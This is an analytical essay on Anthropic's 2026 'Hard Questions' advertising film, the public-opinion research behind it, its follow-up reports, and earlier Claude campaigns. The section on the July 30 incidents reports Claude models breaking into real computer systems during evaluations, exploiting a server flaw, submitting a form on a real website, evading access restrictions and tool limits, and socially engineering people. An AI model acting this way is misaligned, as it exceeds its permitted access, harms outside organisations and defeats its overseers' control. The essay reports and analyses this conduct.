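The website is partly an audio exhibit of the people Anthropic met on its trip around the United States. The entry for Kamille, the substitute teacher with a chronic illness, has her question about diagnosis, a sentence on her experience, her portrait and a recording of her voice. Another prompt on the page is "What's your hope for AI?"

Recordings like these show clearly why a question matters to somebody. An account of six years without a diagnosis explains an interest in medical AI better than a percentage does. The recordings can't show how common the question is, because Anthropic chose whom to record and which recordings to put online. A visitor who has just listened to several strangers talk about their hopes may also be more likely to write something similar.

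According to DesignRush, visitors can submit questions on topics such as job loss, creative work, human connection and powerful technology in the wrong hands. These topics are close to the worries listed in the announcement.

Further down the page, Anthropic says it deals with hard questions "through what we build, from products and models to our research and public commitments". By this definition, almost anything the company does could count as an action, including releasing a new version of Claude. The page also had a link labelled "See our progress so far" on the day the project started, so any progress it described must have been made before the public sent in questions.

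### The survey of 52,000 Americans

The first round of the Anthropic Public Record is Anthropic's largest study of the general public's views on AI. Anthropic (2026) published the results on June 12, four weeks before the film.

The polling company YouGov ran the survey online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It was completed by 51,993 people aged 16 or over in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. YouGov sampled each of these 52 places separately, aiming for about 1,000 people in most and about 500 in six of the smallest, with quotas for age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity. Analysts then weighted the answers, counting some people's more heavily than others', so that the whole sample resembled the US population and small states such as Vermont didn't have too much influence.

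The large sample keeps sampling error small in the national figures. Anthropic gives the margin as plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. The margin is much larger for single states, up to 9.1 points in Wyoming, and only 232 people took part in Alaska.

But the margin of error covers only random sampling error. YouGov's respondents belong to a panel of people who answer surveys online, and Anthropic describes the population it studied as the "internet population". People who stay offline had no chance of taking part. They may well feel differently about AI, and weighting by age and education can only partly correct for that.

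Anthropic asked people to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17. It also gave them a list of 20 possible harms, and they marked each one that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose two or higher as worried, though two meant only "somewhat worried".

The most common fears were job loss (64%), cognitive dependency (56%) and misinformation (52%). Cognitive dependency means relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves. Among the hopes, 48% of people put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's in their top three, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities.

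Anthropic warns that the percentages for hopes and fears aren't comparable, so they don't show that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures. Each person could name 20 fears but only three hopes, and even a very slight fear counted in full. Someone who badly wanted a cure for cancer but cared more about three other things would not be counted in the 48%. The order within each list is more informative than the percentages, though it also depends on what Anthropic chose to put on the lists.

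Anthropic also asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, to find out whether those who fear dependency already depend on it. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concluded that this fear is mostly about the future. That is reasonable, but the question doesn't capture worries about other people's dependency. A parent who never uses AI could worry that a child will not learn to write an essay, and still expect no disruption from losing access to AI.

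Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Anthropic suggested that experience teaches people how to work with AI or shows them its limits. But people who were less worried about AI may also have been the first to use it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results are also a year old. People answered before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and before the September 2026 arguments about extinction. Anthropic calls this round a baseline and plans to repeat the survey regularly.

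### The interviews and focus groups

The second large study covered about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic used its own tool, Anthropic Interviewer, in which Claude asks the questions and follows up on the answers, allowing far more interviews than human staff could manage. Everyone in the study already used Claude and was willing to talk to it about AI, so the results are weak evidence of what people who dislike the technology think.

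Job loss and cognitive dependency were among the top fears here as well. The two studies reached different people in different ways, so this is modest evidence that people didn't report those fears only because the survey listed them. Teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than average to report having seen people's thinking decline firsthand. Anthropic presumes they meant their students.

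Interviews can also bring out hopes that would look odd on a list. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) quotes a worker in Colombia who, thanks to Claude, was able one Tuesday "to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". A lawyer in India who had been afraid of Shakespeare's dense language started reading *Hamlet*. Anthropic picked these examples to illustrate the benefits of AI, and they are not a representative sample of the 81,000 interviews.

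The focus groups are the hardest part of the research to assess. In its July announcement, Anthropic mentions "dozens" of in-person focus groups, and further sessions with groups whose work and traditions bear on the questions that AI raises, but it doesn't say who attended, where they met or what they said. Anthropic also counts its study of anonymised Claude usage data as part of this groundwork, though the data record behaviour rather than opinions.

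The survey and the interviews together covered roughly 133,000 people, which is probably the basis for Creative Moment's statement that the film followed conversations with more than 120,000. "Conversations" is not quite accurate, because about two in five of the 133,000 filled in an online questionnaire.

### How the film compares with the survey

If Anthropic had built the film from the survey's rankings, it would have focused mostly on worries about jobs, thinking and misinformation and on hopes for medicine. The table lists the film's published lines beside the closest survey items.

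| Line in the film | Nearest item in the survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs | Job loss | 64% worried, the most common fear |
| "Can AI be trusted?" | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15%, the lowest of any institution |
| "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" | AI "going rogue" | 27% worried, the least common fear |
| "Maybe it will cure some great things" | Curing diseases | 48% in top three, the most common hope |
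| "Could AI help people stop feeling misunderstood?" | Therapy and reducing loneliness | The lowest-ranked hopes |
| None | Cognitive dependency | 56% worried, the second most common fear |
| None | Misinformation | 52% worried, the third most common fear |
| None | Helping people with disabilities | 36% in top three, the second most common hope |

The 27% comes from The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, a news report that reproduces Anthropic's chart of the fears. The Decoder describes the item as the Hollywood scenario of a rogue AI destroying civilisation. In its text, Anthropic refers only to AI "going rogue", notes that people mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often, and gives no separate figure for human extinction. A rogue AI could do serious harm without killing everyone, so how far the 27% reflects fear of extinction depends partly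 on the exact wording that respondents saw.

The film does include the most common fear in the survey, about jobs, and the most common hope, for cures. Its question "Why do we have to have this stuff?" also fits the survey's findings well. Anthropic asked people about 14 tasks at work, and for most of them a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, but nearly half didn't want its help with research in their own work.

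The largest gap is cognitive dependency. More than half of Americans worry about it and Anthropic mentions it in the announcement, but it doesn't appear in any of the quoted lines. The closest is the wish to be "more human again", which could mean many things. Cognitive dependency may have been an awkward subject for a film that ends with the slogan "Keep thinking".

The hopeful half of the advertisement begins with a hope that few people shared. Few wanted therapy or less loneliness from AI, and Anthropic noted that the least popular hopes were those in which AI might replace human contact. The speaker who hopes to build more connections in the community wants something different, because AI would help people meet each other. Someone who hopes AI will stop people feeling misunderstood may want AI itself to understand them.

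The film also gives the survey's least common fear a prominent place. The question about brakes comes second, ahead of jobs, and the film's most memorable image, of several hundred graves, follows it. An image of forgetful students or fake news would have better reflected the survey's ranking.

There are reasons not to press this too far. The question about brakes is also about who is in charge, and on that the public is much closer to the speaker. In the survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% put prioritising safety over growth in their top three, though only 27% chose slowing AI development for safety. (This is not the same 27% who worried about rogue AI.) More than a quarter of the population is also a lot of people to be worried about rogue AI, and a fear can deserve attention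 because of how bad the outcome would be, even if most people don't share it.

Anthropic said only that viewers could hear "some of these hopes and concerns" in the film, not that it represented them proportionately. The film is a poor guide to what worries Americans most. Anyone who took it as a summary of the research would overestimate Americans' fear of losing control of AI and miss their fear of losing the ability to think.

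### The search for the promised report

Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report comes closest to the report the company promised. Anthropic had published it by October and intends to publish one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". She also writes that the company owes the public an honest account of its work.

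Anthropic organized the report around five goals, which it calls pillars. The first is titled "The technical problems of AI safety are solved," which describes the future Anthropic wants, not something it claims to have achieved. The other four are that safe practices become universal and are backed by law, that AI strengthens democracy and global stability, that it expands prosperity, and that everyone shares the benefits. A single commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust follows the assessment of all five.

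The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* does not mention the Hard Questions project. It describes the report as an account of what Anthropic is doing to serve the public benefit and "of the work ahead". This fits one stated purpose of the project, to chart progress towards Anthropic's public benefit goals, but fits less well with the promise, which was about the questions people sent in. Anthropic could keep that promise most plainly by publishing a list of the questions, each with an action or an admission that there isn't one.

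The foreword gives examples of what Anthropic counts as progress. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which had previously taken up to a day. An International Rescue Committee team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for care during pregnancy but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present, and the team is investigating why. People working in computer security used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

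These examples are specific, and some matter a great deal. But all of them are successes, and they address the hopeful half of the film much better than the worried half. A quicker Ebola report is a reasonable, if partial, response to someone who asks whether AI can help with disease, but it doesn't help someone who asks who decides the rules.

Anthropic has been franker about its failures in other publications. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described an admission in the company's August risk report. For 11 months, Anthropic had not applied the software that screens for help with biological weapons to 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. People worried about AI in the wrong hands would want to know about this kind of shortfall, but few of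 them will read the technical document in which Anthropic disclosed it.

Before the film, Anthropic already had a better model for tracking progress in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, a public archive of safety goals it has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, said it had moderate confidence and explained how it would judge the result. It recorded the goal as completed on October 6. Anthropic judges its own work in the archive, but readers can compare what it said in advance with what happened. A similar public log for questions about jobs or schools would do much to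 keep the July promise.

Anthropic's largest later step on jobs, the most common fear, was financial. Its October 18 announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic listed AI's effects on workers as one example of what the fund could address. It said it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing those effects, and that "bolder approaches may be needed".

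Anthropic said it might explore using the fund to make large donations to charities or to pay particular groups of people directly. As the fund's sole owner, Anthropic keeps control of it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported in November that the company's share filing left it "wiggle room" on its public promise, and that pressure for profits would test that promise. A fund that holds shares in the company is at least harder to forget than a general intention. Anthropic described the fund as a way to pursue its mission, not as a response to the film's question about work.

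Between October 26 and November 10, Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed the share filing and the investor roadshow, two new models and an expansion of its science programme, but no report on the Hard Questions project. In October, Dario Amodei also published a long defence of Anthropic's record, which listed things the company had done for safety to its own disadvantage. Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of that list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the new fund and the company's many published reports but not the Hard Questions project. The omission is reasonable, since inviting questions puts a company at very little disadvantage.

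### Trust, and the incidents of July 30

Anthropic's conduct after July is another test of how it deals with the film's questions, whether or not it had the film in mind. The first question, "Can AI be trusted?", became more pointed three weeks after the release.

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computers, and the model is supposed to attack practice targets. About a month later, in a notice about its alignment and security work, Anthropic said it was analysing the incidents in depth and planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. It also described some changes it had made in the meantime.

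In a letter to Congress, Anthropic argued that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. It later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduced. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that this could have been handled better and took responsibility.

If the test was set up wrongly, Anthropic can fix the set-up, but if the models were pursuing goals that their makers didn't intend, the same behaviour could turn up elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, because a badly configured test can explain how a model was able to reach a real computer but doesn't fully explain why it broke in.

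Anthropic published a further assessment on September 9. Two days later, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cited it as a case of Anthropic's models "socially engineering" people on the internet, which means manipulating them into giving something away. Joe Benton had left the safety team two weeks before and was about to join METR. He compared the incidents with the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but he thought this was "partly a matter of luck". He blamed competition, which in his view pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

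Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and had used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

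Anthropic said that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and that it considered them much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. The explanation in the letter to Congress, a fault in one set of tests, still can't account for all of them, because the report covers Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude as well as its tests. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little way to check how small the impact was.

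Anthropic described the October report as part of an effort to publish more often about how its models behave, and didn't connect the report to the Hard Questions project. But these disclosures are closer to the spirit of the July promise than the success stories in the Public Benefit Report, because they specify what went wrong.

They also show the difference between two kinds of trust that the film's question combines. One is trust that an AI system will stay within its instructions, which the incidents give people good reason to doubt. The other is trust that a company will tell the truth about its AI. Anthropic's record on that is mixed, since it published the incidents itself but then gave Congress an explanation that it could not stand by. Its own survey had already found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government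 and 43% for independent experts.

### The brakes, and the training delay of November 30

Anthropic once had a more definite answer to the question of who would hit the brakes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, used to commit the company to slowing down or stopping on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to Calvin's list, the third version of the policy abandons those commitments. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but that flexibility also lets the company decide not to slow down.

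By September, Anthropic's CEO was publicly arguing for a slowdown. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if a slowdown bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", provided developers used the time to advance alignment.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research would continue.

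The delay was a specific action with a set length, and it probably put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since its competitors were free to carry on. It was also about as direct a response to the question in the film as one company could give. But Amodei presented it as part of his argument about the pace of AI development, not as a reply to the people who had sent in questions.

The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", published a response to the essay in December. It estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

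A six-week delay in training could plausibly set progress back by much less than six weeks. Other companies can reach the same capabilities first, and Anthropic's researchers can use the time for smaller experiments that make the delayed model better once its training starts. Calvin's list also includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, which Amodei regards as ordinary business. A company buying computing power on that scale can make up for a late start fairly quickly.

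The delay could have benefits beyond those few days. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses in its security, or finds a better way to train a model to behave, the next model could be safer even though it arrives at almost the same time. The delay might also make it easier for a competitor or a government to propose a longer one. An estimate of when dangerous capabilities will arrive would not include either benefit.

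As a way to gain time, though, it falls far short of what Amodei asked for in September. The forecasters' estimate depends on a model of how AI research will progress, and such models can easily be off by a factor of two or three. But the estimate would have to be off by a factor of more than a hundred for the delay to add even a year.

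## Two earlier Claude campaigns compared with this one

Mother made two earlier campaigns for Claude, which raised easier questions. In both, the viewer could deal with the problem on screen by using Claude. The problem in "Keep thinking", from September 2025, was almost anything that goes wrong in life. In "A Time and a Place", from February 2026, it was advertising inside other companies' chatbots.

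### "Keep thinking"

Anthropic launched its "Keep thinking" campaign on September 18, 2025. The company already sold a lot of AI to businesses and wanted to become better known among consumers, most of whom used OpenAI's products, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025). It advertised on Netflix and Hulu, during sports broadcasts, in two national newspapers and on posters in a dozen cities.

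Anthropic had done some advertising before this campaign, although the launch text in Creative Salon's *Anthropic Positions 'Claude' as the Problem Solver's AI Of Choice* calls it the company's first entry into paid advertising. Axios recalled a five-second Super Bowl advertisement from 2024 that did little to explain what Claude was. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) described billboards that Anthropic put up around San Francisco in May 2025. One read "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a dig at OpenAI, whose board had briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023.

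The main film lasts 90 seconds. A piano falls, a city blacks out and an ambulance races past while a narrator repeats, "There's never been a worse time." Then the music cuts out and the narrator switches to "There's never been a better time", eventually adding "to have a problem", "to be stuck" and "to be out of ideas". The footage slows down and shows people playing music, fixing bikes, climbing in the desert and launching a rocket. Mother Jones, a magazine with no connection to the agency, noted that screens rarely appear. White lines represent Claude, tracing the climbers' routes and dancers' movements.

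So the turn from worry to hope halfway through the July film was not new, but AI's role had changed. Felix Richter, Mother's global chief creative officer, said the 2025 film "reframes AI as the solution rather than another threat". The threats in that film, such as a falling piano, had nothing to do with AI. AI was the threat in the July film, which Mother made ten months later for the same client and under the same slogan.

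Some reviewers were delighted with "Keep thinking". Griffin, in *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign*, joked that the industry's marketing message had so far been that everyone was going to die, or at least lose their job, and that nobody could do anything about it. He thought Anthropic had fixed this with very basic marketing, by showing people how the product improves their lives. His description of earlier AI marketing fits the first half of the July film fairly well.

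Others found the 2025 film evasive. AdPulp called it a product argument "dressed up as zeitgeist", arguing that better tools for solving problems don't make this the best time to have problems. Mother Jones called the campaign "pseudo-humanist" and compared it to the friendly films that the designers Charles and Ray Eames began making for IBM in 1958, when people associated computers with nuclear weapons. On this view, Anthropic was using pictures of happy, active people to hide what frightens the public about AI. In July 2026 critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had shown the frightening part on television.

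The best evidence on ordinary viewers comes from iSpot, a company that measures advertising, which showed a 30-second version to Americans aged 16 to 49. Only 46% could recall the brand, compared with a norm of 62%. An equal share said they were more likely to consider Claude, which is about average for software advertisements, but 14% said the advertisement had turned them off, which is above average. Several viewers could not tell what Anthropic was selling. One man liked the theme of solving problems but lost interest when the advertisement "implied that AI was the answer". The 90-second version was more popular with the least technical viewers.

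### "A Time and a Place"

The next campaign took its subject from OpenAI's plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on January 16, announced that the company would soon test them with American adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The advertisements would appear at the bottom of an answer, clearly labeled, when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see people's conversations, and it ruled out advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

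Anthropic released four comic films on February 4. In each one a person asks for advice, and an actor playing the chatbot begins to help in a soothing voice and then tries to sell something. Carroll (2026), in *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign*, described all four:

- "Betrayal": A man asks a therapist how to communicate better with his mother, and hears about a dating site for younger men who are looking for older women.
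- "Deception": A woman presents her business idea to a mentor, who recommends a payday loan.
- "Treachery": A student asks a teacher whether an essay makes a clear argument, and the teacher starts on jewellery discounts.
- "Violation": A short man at an outdoor gym asks how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer offers him insoles that will make him an inch taller.

Anthropic bought television time for two of them around the Super Bowl on February 8. "Betrayal" ran for 60 seconds before kick-off, and "Violation" ran for 30 seconds during the game, when a 30-second slot cost around $8 million.

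The versions Anthropic first put online ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In the version shown during the game, Anthropic instead said that advertising has its proper times and places, but added, "Your conversations with AI should not be one of them," according to Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films*. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reported that the company had intended the change from the start, which suggests it was not a response to OpenAI's complaint. The second line is gentler because it states an opinion without making a prediction about anyone else's product.

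Anthropic published a pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, alongside the films. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would look for the most likely cause, but one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thought that even separate, labelled advertisements would give a company an incentive to keep people chatting for longer. It did not rule out changing the policy, but said it would be open about why if it needed to do so.

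Daniela Amodei said on *Good Morning America* that the advertisement was not about OpenAI or "any other company other than us", but this is hard to believe. *A Time and a Place*, the campaign's entry for D&AD, a British design and advertising award, describes the campaign as a set of funny films "that showed just how unfunny our competitor's motives really are". In its Clio Awards entry, *A Time And A Place* (2026), Mother explains that the writers put the same questions to a competitor's chatbot and borrowed its phrasing so that viewers would recognise it instantly.

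### Altman's charge of dishonesty

Altman replied on X the day the films came out. He said he had laughed, but he called them "clearly dishonest" and wrote that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" because users would reject it. He also accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people". Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reported that he accused the company of being "authoritarian" as well. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, added, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

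Altman had a point about the scenes. OpenAI had promised to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's answers, and all four jokes depend on a sales pitch in the middle of an answer. The therapy scene probably also falls under mental health, where OpenAI had said it would show no advertisements. A football viewer who had not read OpenAI's plan could easily have thought ChatGPT was about to behave like this.

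The slogan was true, since advertisements were coming to AI. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* (2026) reported both Altman's complaint and OpenAI's statement that it would choose ads based on the "current conversation". A man who asked about getting fit might well see an ad for insoles below the advice. The films exaggerate this for comedy, and most viewers know that comic ads do so.

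OpenAI later expanded its advertising. In March it said the test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in May it announced plans for the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It has since written about finding "more native" ways for businesses to interact with ChatGPT users, which in advertising usually means blending in better with the surrounding content. This is roughly the drift Anthropic had warned about in its pledge, though it is still far from the scene in Anthropic's ad where a therapist recommends a dating site.

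### Downloads, viewers and prizes

Anthropic got more measurable results from the Super Bowl than from "Keep thinking", though the numbers vary a lot. Claude's average daily downloads rose 32%, from 37,400 in the three days before the game to 49,200 from Sunday to Tuesday, according to data from the app research firm Appfigures reported in ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*. Claude climbed from 41st to 7th in Apple's US app rankings. Its daily users rose 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT, according to bank data in EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*.

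Appfigures' own article, *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), is much more positive. It estimates that downloads rose from about 63,000 a day in mid-January to more than 170,000 on the day of the game and 225,000 on February 17. The smaller figures probably cover only the United States. Ariel also compared the week of the game with a week in January, before Anthropic had released the films, so the comparison includes the effect of the early publicity. Claude's downloads rose by 211% over that period, while its main rivals' downloads were flat or fell.

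It is hard to say how much of this the films caused, because new models also attract downloads, and Goldman noted that Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the week before the game. Later growth is even harder to attribute. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that Claude had reached first place in the App Store, but that followed Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, when some ChatGPT users were urging each other to cancel their accounts. The films may have helped by making Claude the obvious alternative.

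In its case study, Mother claims that searches for Claude rose sevenfold and that sentiment was "94% positive/neutral". The sentiment figure is less impressive than it looks, because most posts express no clear feeling. In an analysis of posts on X quoted by Marketing Brew, about 15% of mentions were positive and 3.5% negative for Claude and ChatGPT alike, which makes both brands over 96% positive or neutral. Mother also says that only 17% of people had heard of Claude before the Super Bowl, compared with 95% for the market leader, but it gives no figure for afterwards.

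Marketing experts liked the films more than the public did. In the Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026), a student panel gave the in-game film an A for clearly distinguishing Claude from its rivals, and gave OpenAI's commercial a C. Both companies finished near the bottom of USA Today's Ad Meter, where viewers rate the commercials, according to Particle News. One likely reason is that the joke depends on knowing that OpenAI was planning to sell advertising, which most football fans had no reason to know.

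On June 26 the Cannes Lions jury awarded the Film Grand Prix, the advertising industry's highest honour for film, to the campaign's therapist and gym films, from 1,469 entries. A third film from the campaign won a gold. In Cannes Lions' *Final winners announced for Glass* (2026), jury president Pelle Sjoenell praised Anthropic for taking on the market leader by "using its own announcement against it, like corporate aikido". Anthropic released the July film, made by the same agency, 13 days later, and it was being widely mocked less than three weeks after the award.

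### The three campaigns side by side

| | "Keep thinking" | "A Time and a Place" | "There's hope in hard questions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat on screen | Everyday trouble and a world full of problems | A chatbot that sells things to people who confide in it | Loss of control, surveillance, lost jobs, and graves |
| Who is to blame | Nobody | AI companies that sell advertising, meaning OpenAI | Nobody by name, though AI is the cause |
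| What Claude offers | Help with hard problems | Conversations without advertisements | Nothing specific |
| Rivals | No notable reply | A long rebuttal from Altman | A joke from Altman |
| Reviewers | Praise for its optimism, complaints that it was vague or evasive | Strong praise and major awards | Praise in the trade, anger about the gravestones |

The Super Bowl films criticized advertising in chatbots, and Anthropic could honestly offer Claude as an alternative because it had decided not to sell ads there. It could also keep that commitment without help from anyone else. But switching chatbots won't help a viewer who worries about who will hit the brakes, and Anthropic can't solve that problem by changing Claude, because other companies would carry on.

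This may also explain why the rivals behaved so differently. In February, Altman had to respond to a claim about his own product. In *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who thought Altman was wrong to dispute the claim at such length, because a market leader who argues with a smaller company makes that company look important. In July, Altman had nothing to rebut, since the film makes no claim about OpenAI, and he only had to say that he had taken it for satire.

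OpenAI staff had already complained in February that Anthropic was too gloomy. Daniel Steigman, who worked on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that he preferred "OpenAI's positive outlook on AI over Anthropic's negative one". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted this and called it a fundamental difference between the companies. The worst outcome in the four sketches they were criticising is an unwanted pair of insoles, so "negative" would have been a fairer description of the first half of the July film.

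Amazon had already brought death into an AI commercial that year. Its ad at the same Super Bowl showed the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining ways its assistant Alexa might kill him. The Kellogg School of Management panel gave it a C and called it "a bizarre message in a world where people already are nervous about AI". Ad Meter's voters were more favorable, placing it 11th. But Amazon was making fun of the fear, and Hemsworth only imagined the deaths. Mother's July film has no joke to make the graves seem less serious.

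The worries in the July film are also much harder to separate from Anthropic's own business. Anthropic does not sell advertising in its chatbot, so in February it could criticise other companies for doing so. But it does build the kind of AI that somebody might one day need to stop. The question about jobs also involves its customers. Anthropic said in February that more than 80% of its revenue came from businesses, and if AI does take almost all of the jobs, it will be because businesses like these use it to do the work.

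Not every worry in the film can be traced to Anthropic in this way. Claude does not run the cameras that scan faces in a crowd, and OpenAI, Google and others are also building powerful models. But the film names none of these companies, so the only one a viewer could connect with the burning house and the graves was Anthropic, which had paid for the advertisement. An Instagram commenter quoted by Fast Company Middle East made that connection, writing that "the gloom and doom from the first half is Claude's business model".

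## The objection that a company should not advertise itself with the dangers of its product

The Instagram commenter who called gloom and doom "Claude's business model" made a common complaint, though critics mean different things by it. Some think Anthropic is insincere because it gains a good reputation by worrying about a technology it is building quickly. Others believe the danger is real and fear that advertisements like this will lead people to ignore it. A third group thinks the company exaggerates the danger because a frightening technology also sounds powerful.

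These complaints don't fit together very well. Someone who thinks the warnings are overblown has little reason to mind if the public stops believing them. A good answer to one complaint may therefore not answer another.

### Credit for worrying

Landymore wrote that Anthropic was doing what it does best, "putting on its most concerned face" to convince people that it is the good guy of the industry. Jeff Beer was milder in Fast Company Middle East. He found the film's questions compelling and thought everybody should ask them, but wrote that it was "feeling a bit rich for many" to hear them from one of the companies leading people down this road "at breakneck speed".

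The objection is that Anthropic gets the public's trust for being worried, when a cautious company would have to earn it by going slowly. This doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be lying, and its staff may worry a great deal, as several of them have said. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* made a similar point in June, describing Anthropic as one of the fastest-moving companies even though it wanted everyone to be ready to slow down.

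Beer also thought Anthropic had made its own position harder. A company that presents itself as the better choice in a divisive industry sets the standard by which people judge its later advertisements, and Anthropic had done that with its Super Bowl films in February. On this view, some of the anger in July resulted from the success of those films.

Supporters answered that the film was candid. Some YouTube commenters found it beautiful, and Creative Moment liked its lack of corporate reassurance. In *Claude vende i dubbi sull’intelligenza artificiale* ("Claude sells doubts about artificial intelligence"), an article for an Italian advertising site, Ferri (2026) called it brave to show people's fears about work, control and the future instead of the usual talk of all-powerful technology. The headline also included the claim that fear was becoming a brand strategy.

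The film presents the public's fears openly, but is much less open about Anthropic's part in causing them. None of the quoted speakers asks why Anthropic is building AI that somebody might need to stop. One person comes closest by asking why we have to have this stuff at all, but the question goes unanswered.

Beer's point that critics would have called a playful advertisement trivial partly defends Anthropic. It is probably true, but it shows only that any advertisement about AI in general would have annoyed people, not that they were wrong to be annoyed by this one. Anthropic could also have advertised something narrower, as it did in February, or not advertised at all. Beer did not clearly endorse the film either, concluding that advertising alone could not fix the problem.

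A better defence is that a developer can worry about powerful AI and build it quickly without contradiction. If other companies are going to build it anyway, a worried developer might do more good by staying at the front than by leaving the field to people who worry less. But every leading company can make this argument, including one that simply wants to win. A worried company and one that only wants to win look much the same from the outside, at least until staying in front and being careful require different decisions.

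### Spoiling other people's warnings

Rob Bensinger called it "seriously bad" to make AI risk part of an image campaign, because people may then dismiss true warnings as marketing. Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, but he posts his own views, not necessarily his employer's. He was already a critic of Anthropic. In an online discussion about effective altruism, he recalled that when somebody asked what harm the movement had done, he "went off on Anthropic" and the movement's entanglement with it.

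He objects to Anthropic improving its image by using the possibility that AI could kill people. He would presumably have no quarrel with the company for stating that danger plainly. In the same discussion, he complained of a culture of caginess and of trying to sound reassuringly mundane, which he thought had damaged the debate about AI risk.

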